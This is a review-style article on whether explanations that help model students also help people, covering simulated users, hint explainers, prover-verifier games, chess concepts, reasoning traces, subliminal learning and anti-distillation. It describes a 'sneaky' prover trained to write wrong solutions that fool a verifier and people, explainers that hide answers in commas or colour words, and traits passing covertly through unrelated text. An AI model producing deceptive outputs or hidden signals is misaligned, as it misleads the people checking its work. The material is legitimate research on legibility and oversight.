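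Predictions for individuals were much less useful. On the American survey, looking up the most common answer among people with similar characteristics predicted a person's answer correctly 59% of the time, and no model did better. On the international survey, the lookup was right about 39% of the time and the models 17% to 28%.

People's characteristics also predicted the models' answers far better than they predict real people's answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the most and least extreme groups was typically more than twice the real gap. The most extreme group in the model's answers was the wrong one in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The exaggeration was no smaller in larger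 models.

When researchers ask a model to play a novice and then an expert, it may also exaggerate the difference between them. The test would then overstate how much the value of an explanation depends on expertise. The surveys do not show whether this happens. A large simulated difference may sometimes be correct, because expertise affects performance on a task more directly than political views affect confidence in banks.

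### The dispute over simulating human psychology

Supporters of simulated participants point to the many published results that language models reproduce. In the replication of 156 experiments described earlier, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they often showed effects where people had shown none. Reviewing earlier work, Gröner and Chiou report successes in economic games, film choices, moral judgements and political surveys, and conclude that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but not its strength.

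A more ambitious approach is to train a model on human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur is a human-response model, like the one Shu and colleagues trained on hints, but it has a much broader purpose.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models generalise to text that looks similar, which need not have a similar meaning. They tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. For example, a man who sets traps for stray cats became a man who sets traps for rats. A total of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely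 ethical). The models' ratings correlated with people's as follows:

| Model | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.2 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4. For example, people rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated both at about 3.8.

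The high correlations for the original scenarios are less impressive than they look. Every scenario's average human rating was either below −1.9 or at least 2.4. A rater who only sorted the acts into good and bad, and gave every act in a group the same score, would have reached a correlation of 0.99. The reworded scenarios are a harder test because many are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

The case against Centaur is weaker than the case against the GPT models. Its original and reworded ratings were more alike than people's (a correlation of 0.83 against 0.54), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A second test, which compared how people's and Centaur's ratings changed with the wording, found a significant difference (p = 0.003). Centaur also did no better than the Llama model it was built from, so its training on human responses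 had no visible benefit here. Schröder and colleagues wrote the new scenarios to expose this kind of failure, so the results show that it occurs but not how often it would affect an ordinary study.

The two sides disagree more about psychology than about practice. Schröder and colleagues reject language models as participants but accept them for pilot tests and refining materials. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users, then checking the main conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks.

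### Which findings apply to explanations

The results on reliance apply most directly to explanations that change how certain an AI system sounds. Suppose that a person follows the system's answer with probability $r$ and otherwise uses their own judgement, and that the wording does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an explanation changes $r$ from $r_0$ to $r_1$, then

$$\text{accuracy gain} = (\text{system's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy}) \times (r_1 - r_0)$$

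In the trivia game, replacing a moderate opening with a confident one raised people's reliance by 32 points and that of a simulated user, Mistral Small, by 10. If the system were right 80% of the time and the person 60%, this change would raise people's accuracy by 6.5 points and the simulated user's by 2. If the system were right only 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by the same amounts. The simulated user would get the direction right in both cases but understate the benefit and the harm by more than two-thirds.

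The trivia game is less relevant to explanations that give reasons, because players never saw the agent's answer and so had nothing to check. A good reason should make people follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. A single reliance rate cannot show whether that happens, so researchers need separate rates for right and wrong answers, from both people and simulated users.

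Schröder and colleagues' result is a warning for counterfactual simulation, where the altered question may differ from the original by a single word. A simulated user that overlooks the change will repeat the original answer even when the explanation gives a reason to expect a different one. But these questions, unlike moral ratings, have correct answers, so researchers can measure how often a model makes this mistake before using it in place of people.

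The failure to predict individual survey answers is less of a concern than the exaggerated cooperation. An accuracy gain is an average over many people, and a model can estimate an average well without predicting each person's behavior. Exaggerated cooperation, however, could affect some explanations more than others. A simulated user that reads every word may benefit from a long explanation that people would skip, and that explanation would then rank above a shorter one that people would use.

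## Do explanations trained to help a model also help people?

An explainer trained to raise a model student's score may exploit the student's errors instead of helping people. In one study, where the task was to judge whether a text was AI-written, people gained much more from an explainer trained on human decisions than from one trained on a model student's score. In a study of school maths, however, training against a small model kept solutions easy for people to check. In chess, grandmasters improved after studying ideas that a student network had been able to learn, but the study had no control group.

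### Turning human decisions into a reward

Shu and colleagues took Reddit posts that were older than ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary. Three language models wrote hints about the posts, and volunteers used the hints to judge whether a person or GPT-5.4 had written each of 2,712 posts. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, recognising 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

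The human-response model learned from these 21,263 decisions. Shu and colleagues tested it on posts it had not seen, each with two sets of hints. The model had to identify the set that had led more people to the right answer. It scored 64.1%, with half a point for each tie in the human data.

This score is better than it looks, because an average of only 3.9 people had judged each post with each set of hints. Suppose one set has a true accuracy of 60% and the other 40%, and four people judge each. The better set will come out ahead 59% of the time and tie 23% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better set would score only 71%, with ties counted as half. On pairs where the observed accuracies differed by at least 25 points, the human-response model scored 72.4%.

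The hints mattered more to the model's predictions than the posts did. Shu and colleagues measured the model's errors by log loss, which is 0.69 for a coin toss and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.67 for a version that saw only the post and 0.57 for the full model.

They then trained an explainer, the open language model Qwen 3.6 27B. It saw each post without its true label and wrote eight sets of hints. The reward for a set was

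$$r(x,e,y) = \log S(a=y \mid x,e)$$

where $x$ is the post, $e$ the hints, $y$ the true author (human or AI), and $S(a=y \mid x,e)$ the human-response model's probability that a person will answer correctly. The logarithm keeps the order of the explanations but gives more weight to cases where people are likely to be wrong. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

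Training maximised the average of this reward minus two penalties:

$$r(x,e,y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{len}(e)$$

The first penalty grows as the explainer $\pi$ moves away from its untrained version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the second grows with the length of the hints. Shu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 and $\gamma$ to 0.001 per token.

### Replacing the people with a language model

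Shu and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with decisions from Qwen 3.6 instead of people. Qwen made the same number of decisions about the same posts, and a second response model learned to predict them.

To compare the two explainers, they recruited 1,277 new participants, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Each participant saw hints from one source or no hints at all. The figures are estimated percentages of correct answers, after adjusting for differences between participants and between posts:

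| Hints | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Untrained explainer | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Untrained, shown examples of good and bad hints | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Trained to identify the author itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Trained on language-model decisions | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

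The 95% confidence interval is 62.2% to 65.3% for training on human decisions, 53.5% to 56.8% for training on language-model decisions, and 47.6% to 52.8% for no hints. Training on human decisions therefore did 8.6 points better than training on language-model decisions, with an interval of roughly 6 to 11 points.

People who saw hints from an explainer trained on the language model's decisions were 5 points more accurate than people who saw no hints (roughly 2 to 8), and 4 points more accurate than people who saw the untrained explainer's hints (roughly 0 to 8). So some of the gain transferred to people, but training on human decisions improved on the untrained explainer by 12.6 points, about three times as much. Training on the language model's decisions also had no clear advantage over training the explainer to identify the author correctly.

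The likely reason is that Qwen did not need the hints. With the original hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people were near chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that it could already recognise AI-written text. If it would have judged a post correctly with any of the eight sets of hints, its decisions are weak evidence of which set would help a person. Shu and colleagues did not report Qwen's accuracy without hints, so this explanation remains untested.

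The experiment also used only one language model and one prompt in place of people. Shu and colleagues describe Qwen as acting as a human participant, but they only prompt it to decide who wrote the text. A weaker model, or a prompt describing the mistakes people make, might produce a better reward.

Another weakness is that the website did not offer all seven conditions at the same time, so different kinds of visitors may have taken part in different conditions. This could explain small differences in the table, but probably not a gap of almost nine points.

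Training on what people like did not work well either. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between two sets of hints and trained an explainer to produce the kind people chose. In a later test, people preferred its hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time. Yet people using its hints reached only 54.0% accuracy. In the training choices, people had also favoured longer hints, choosing the longer set 58.7% of the time when the difference was more than 50 words.

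Training on human decisions also helped in a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. Shu and colleagues collected 11,615 decisions to train the reward, then tested the hints on 480 people. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints (48.4% to 52.9%), 51.2% with hints from an untrained explainer that had seen examples (48.1% to 54.2%), and 61.7% with the trained explainer's hints (59.3% to 64.1%). Shu and colleagues did not train an explainer on language-model decisions for this task, so they compared training on human decisions with training on model decisions only for the Reddit posts.

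### What did the successful hints tell people?

The hints never stated whether a person or an AI had written a post, but their wording often suggested one or the other. In one AI-written post, a supposed student needed help with a project but was "not looking for someone to do the project for me". The explainer trained on human decisions described this phrase as a carefully balanced disclaimer, which sounds like AI writing. The explainer trained on language-model decisions described it as a clear boundary about academic integrity and also pointed to signs of "emotional vulnerability", which sound human.

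Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify hints by the author they seemed to suggest. For AI-written posts, it classified 81.4% of the hints from the explainer trained on human decisions as suggesting AI, compared with less than 40% for every other explainer.

This difference could account for nearly all of the improvement on AI posts. In the original human data, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints suggested AI and 37.3% when they suggested a human. If people reacted to the new hints in the same way, their accuracy on AI posts would be

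$$0.814 \times 65.3\% + 0.186 \times 37.3\% \approx 60\%$$

They actually scored about 61%. The same calculation gives at most 48.5% for the other explainers, and their scores ranged from 42% to 48%.

The explainer may therefore have learned mainly to recognise AI-written posts and to convey its verdict in words people understand. That still helps people decide correctly, but it falls short if the aim was to teach them what to look for. Participants' accuracy did not rise detectably as they judged more posts (p = 0.168).

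Showing some people only the system's verdict would have revealed whether the hints added anything. The explainer trained to identify the author was right 85.6% of the time, so people who just followed its verdict would have done far better than 63.8%. Shu and colleagues left out verdicts so that people would judge for themselves instead of deferring to the system.

The results also show the distortion that training can introduce into a reward. Shu and colleagues compared the human-response model's predictions with people's unadjusted accuracy in the final experiment:

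| Explainer trained on | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Language-model decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Identifying the author | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| People's preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The model overestimated only the explainer trained on its scores. It predicted that this explainer would beat the one trained on language-model decisions by 16.1 points, almost twice the real difference. But it still ranked the best explainer first, and people's accuracy improved substantially. The model's scores were a good enough reward for this amount of training, but its predictions could not replace the final test with people.

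### School maths that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had more success using a model student as a reward in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted a language model to write solutions whose correctness people could easily judge. A large model, the prover, solved school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, read each solution and scored how likely it was to be correct. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, but pretraining the verifier took about a thousand times less computing power.

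Training alternated between the two models over several rounds. The verifier first learned to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover was then instructed to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier's training data for the next round included these incorrect solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to deceive it.

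Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A helpful prover thus gains from a convincing correct solution and loses from a convincing incorrect one. In either role, a solution that convinces the verifier no more than average costs one point.

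For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. Excluding four people who performed no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover, so their accuracy could not rise just because later versions solved more problems.

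The contractors became more accurate and faster over successive rounds of training. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from the model before training, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't state the percentages.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

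The verifier therefore helped keep the solutions easy for people to judge, where ordinary training had made them harder to judge, but it did not make them clearly easier to judge than they had been at the start. The human test also had no condition in which people saw only the final answer, so it did not measure how much seeing a solution improves people's accuracy.

Training with the verifier made solutions more readable, but it improved problem-solving only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. In their tests with smaller models, the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version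 of the earlier method. But they did not repeat the human test, so it is unclear whether people would find the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

### Deliberately flawed solutions

The sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but claims that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to return to the question to find the mistake.

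Contractors still detected a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues show this in a graph but don't give the percentages. If flaws that deceive the small verifier also deceive people, the verifier resembles people in its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about helpful solutions. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because it should have made people better at finding flaws.

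### Chess ideas for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a model student to select what to teach, rather than training an explainer. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that could explain why it preferred one sequence of moves to another. They called each pattern a concept and collected positions that illustrated it.

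To find out which concepts could be taught, the researchers used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student to imitate the finished program on some of those positions, then tested it on others. A control copy, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less.

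This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, and a move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts:

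| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the published totals imply a standard error of at least 0.32. With that value, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles, so the improvement is still statistically significant but much less certain.

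Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so differences in difficulty should not consistently favour the second test. But the grandmasters may have improved simply because seeing AlphaZero's moves prompted them to look for unusual ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the control network did, would have separated this general effect from the effect of learning the concepts.

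The grandmasters studied only concepts that had passed the filter, so a different comparison would be needed to show that the student network was a good stand-in for people. The grandmasters might have learned some of the rejected concepts equally well, but nobody tested that. The results are consistent with the idea that people can also learn the concepts that a network can learn, but they do not show that the filter helped to find such concepts.

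An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that teaching an AI system may be inherently different from teaching people. One grandmaster apparently did not learn a concept that involved gaining space on the board despite having fewer pieces or pawns. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one. The researchers speculate that these players had learned the concept but trusted their familiar strategies more.

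### What might decide whether the gain transfers?

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Training or selection | Can people check the explanation? | Model student's ability | Examples designed to mislead the student | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, language-model decisions | Hardly | Far above people's | No | Small gain |
| Hints, human decisions | Hardly | Predicts people's answers | No | Large gain |
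| Maths solutions | Yes, step by step | Far below the explainer's | Yes, in every round | Solutions stayed easy to judge |
| Chess concepts | Yes, by analysing the moves | Well below the explainer's | No | Improvement, but no control group |

Explanations trained to help a model may be more likely to help people when people can check them. A small model and a person can both verify that 3 × 3 = 9, so breaking a solution into simple, correct steps can help both. Hints about writing style have no such common standard. Whether "emotional vulnerability" suggests a human or an AI author depends on what the reader believes about AI writing. Those beliefs may differ between people and a language model, so a hint that helps one may mislead the other.

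Training on human decisions worked despite this problem because the human-response model learned how people interpret the hints. This also makes the method risky when people cannot check what they read. If someone reversed the correct labels in the reward, the same training would favour hints that lead people to the wrong answer.

**How much the model student already knows.** The student needs room to improve, but it also has to be able to use the explanation. Kirchner and colleagues got similar training results with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions got worse. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of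 a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Schut and colleagues likewise chose a student that did not yet know the concept, whereas Qwen could often recognise AI-written posts that people could not. This pattern suggests choosing a model student whose accuracy without explanations is close to people's, though that does not guarantee similar gains from explanations. No study here varied the student's ability and then ran a sound test with people. The only human data on the equally large verifier come from Kirchner and colleagues' flawed pilot.

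**A model student can learn to resist misleading explanations.** Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, and by later rounds the prover needed more training to deceive it.

They also tried training without roles, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to deceive, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This may mean that the sneaky role matters, but the result comes from the same pilot. The verifier in this version also learned from incorrect solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of misleading examples.

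Shu and colleagues did not update their human-response model while training the explainer. The model's training data included many hints that misled people, but none that the explainer had developed to raise its score. People still gained 13.6 points over having no hints, so the model did not need retraining for a short run that kept the explainer close to its starting point. A longer run might require retraining, which could use the 3,779 human decisions about the trained explainer's hints from the final experiment.

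## Can a model learn from text that people cannot use?

Yes, a model can decode explanations that mean nothing to a person, and it can improve at a task by training on text about something else. It is less certain that people gain nothing from the same text. In two studies of reasoning written by language models, people gave their opinions of the text, but the studies did not test whether it made them more accurate.

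### Highlights that give away the answer

If the highlights marked the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, a model that sees them would predict every verdict correctly. A person who doesn't know the rule would learn nothing from a highlighted "This" or "film", so if they guessed 62% of the verdicts correctly without the highlights, they would still guess 62% correctly with them. With practice and feedback they might spot the pattern, but they still wouldn't know why the classifier reached its verdicts.

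The highlighted position is a shortcut that gives away the right answer without conveying the understanding the explanation was meant to provide. Such codes can arise without anyone designing them. Some researchers train an explainer, which selects words from a text, together with a reader, which guesses the label from those words. Both succeed when the reader guesses correctly, even if the words make no sense to a person. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) points out that the explainer could select a single comma for one label and a single full stop for the other. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), this happened in a 2019 experiment, where an explainer that received a classifier's predicted label learned to select a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

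Codes can also look like real explanations. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes an explainer that selects words from beer reviews. The researchers penalised it for selecting more than three passages or more than a fifth of the words, and it tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". An explainer like this can use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. A person who saw the highlighted colours might think the system was judging the beer's appearance.

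Some hints that give away an answer help people. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the best hints probably conveyed the explainer's verdict in wording that people already associated with AI or human authors, whereas people can't read a code made of commas in the same way.

### What hiding the explanation prevents

Such codes do not help the students trained by Pruthi and colleagues, which are given no explanations at test time. During training, the student already has the classifier's prediction for each review, so a code for that prediction adds no information.

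Pruthi and colleagues tested this by encoding each review's sentiment in the position of its highlights. They highlighted the first 10% of the words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. A BERT student that learned from 2,000 reviews with attention regularisation agreed with the classifier 88.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a student without highlights. The highlights lowered agreement because the regularisation penalty drew the student's attention to the opening words, whatever they were.

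One apparent exception was an older type of student, which had to predict the highlights as an extra exercise. After 4,000 reviews, it reached 77.4% with the code and 71.1% without highlights. But random highlights also raised its score, to 75.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra exercise. A researcher who compared the code only with no highlights would have credited the code with a gain of 6 points.

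Hiding explanations at test time therefore blocks codes, but anything that changes the student during training can still affect its score, including the style of the text and, in some cases, hidden traits of the model that wrote it. The method also doesn't work for trained readers and simulated users, because they need to see the explanation during the test.

### Reasoning that trains models well but is hard to read

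DeepSeek R1 is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Developers often fine-tune smaller models on such reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares R1's reasoning with three alternatives, both as training material for models and as text for people to read.

The questions were about overlapping periods of time. For example, a list gives the dates of a man's jobs, and the model has to name his other employer while he worked at Haigazian University. In the training data, the correct answer always followed one of four kinds of text: R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation based on it, or a short rule-based text that named the time relation and quoted the relevant fact. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

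R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3 8B. The rule-based text did worse than the other three kinds. A hundred people then rated the texts, 25 for each kind. Each person read five questions with the predicted answer and the reasoning, and used scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Rule-based text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
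| Helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Ranking the texts by how easily people followed them gives almost the opposite order to ranking them by how much the models learned. People found R1's reasoning the hardest to follow and the rule-based text the easiest, but the models generally learned most from R1's reasoning and least from the rule-based text.

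The participants rated the reasoning with the predicted answer in view and never had to answer a question themselves, so this does not show that R1's reasoning helps people least. Ratings can be a poor guide to usefulness. Shu and colleagues found that participants liked one explainer's hints but gained little accuracy from them. A proper comparison would have people study one kind of text and then answer new questions without it.

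The models also had a different task from the people. A model trained on reasoning learns to write similar reasoning before it answers, and the extra steps give it more computation, so long, hesitant text may be worth imitating even if it explains the answer badly. A person who wants to understand an answer doesn't need to imitate the text.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same three researchers replaced the correct rule-based text with false text in the same format. It named the wrong time relation and quoted the wrong fact, but the correct answer still followed. The figures show the percentage of correct answers on the questions about time:

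| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3 | 44.7 | 82.9 |
| Correct reasoning, then answer | 52.9 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Incorrect reasoning, then answer | 63.9 | 45.6 | 79.3 |

On the accuracy-gain test, Qwen3 1.7B gained 3.6 points from the false reasoning and lost 7.4 points from the true reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of the reasoning rather than its meaning. A person who followed the false reasoning would look up the wrong fact.

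Incorrect reasoning beat correct reasoning in only three of seven comparisons across three datasets, and in one of those three the difference was less than a point. On questions from a search engine, correct reasoning was better by 5 to 6 points for both models tested. Still, if a model student sometimes gains more from false explanations than from true ones, its gains are an unreliable measure of the explanations' content.

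### Learning a skill from unrelated text

A student can even learn from text with no apparent connection to the task. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

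A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start with, and let $\delta$ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

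$$\Delta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction and never against it, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for other reasons too, and the argument no longer holds.

Skills can pass between models in the same way as traits such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen 3.6 to count letters in a string of words. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training another copy, the student, on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers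 of both models, the student's accuracy reached 59.8%. A student trained on answers from the original Qwen model, which had no training in counting, scored 26.6%.

If someone presented those answers as explanations of how to count letters, the student's accuracy would rise by 17 to 33 points, but a person could read all 11,000 and find no advice on counting. Hiding the text at test time would not expose the problem, because the skill would already be in the student's parameters.

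This matters most when a researcher trains a student on explanations written by a related model. The student may grow more like the explainer whatever the explanations contain, and that will raise its score on a test of how well it imitates the explainer. Simulated users don't have this problem because their parameters stay fixed while they read. Neither does a fixed model student that only scores explanations during an explainer's training.

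Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a much smaller model while training all its parameters. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, although it may be weak or absent in many ordinary settings.

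### Rewriting text so that models learn less

By contrast, companies that sell access to reasoning models want customers to be able to read the reasoning but don't want competitors to train models on it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, try to achieve both by rewriting the reasoning in two ways.

One change removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information for a reader, but a student model often fails to predict them, and training makes larger adjustments for words that a model did not expect. If $p_i$ is the probability that the student gives to word $i$, and $y$ is the word that actually comes next, the squared size of the training signal at the model's output is

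$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

With only two possible words, this is 0.02 if the student gave the correct word a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 if it gave that word a probability of 0.1. Cutting the self-talk removes some of the strongest training signals.

The other change puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a result before they prove it. But a model writes one word at a time, so a student that imitates the new order has to write each conclusion before working it out.

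Ding and colleagues trained students on about 17,000 pieces of reasoning, either original or rewritten. The figures are average scores on four tests of maths, coding and science:

| Student | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69.8 | 63.7 |

On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the largest student's score fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. The rewriting makes the reasoning less useful for training, but not useless.

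There is little evidence about people. Thirty-one people each compared four pairs of texts and chose the more informative one or called it a tie. In the 62 comparisons between original and rewritten reasoning, most judged the two about equally informative. They clearly preferred the rewritten reasoning to summaries. But nobody tested whether they could follow the rewritten reasoning, find an error in it, or solve a similar problem afterwards. Ding and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording and meaning survived, but that doesn't test readability either.

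The result still matters for model students. A researcher who used one to compare the two versions would conclude that the original was much better, even though there is no evidence that people would benefit more from it.

Other defences make the text worse for everyone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Antidistillation Sampling, often produces ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the same method could switch languages partway through an English problem. When both models and people would struggle with a text, a fall in the model student's score does not show that they differ. Rewriting can also do far more damage than Ding and colleagues' method does. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026),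 a small Llama model scored 57.7% on school maths after training on the original reasoning, 8.6% after training on a rewritten version and 5.2% after training on the final answers alone.

### How well do the remedies work?

Pruthi and colleagues require that people be able to read the explanations, which makes it harder to pass on the classifier's parameters. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to highlight 20 words in a 200-word review, so the highlights on one review can carry about 90 bits. The highlights on 2,000 such reviews could carry about 180,000 bits, while BERT has over 100 million parameters. But a code for the verdict needs only one bit per review, so no useful limit on length will exclude it. The readability rule doesn't exclude it either, because the code based on first and second words uses a format that anyone can read.

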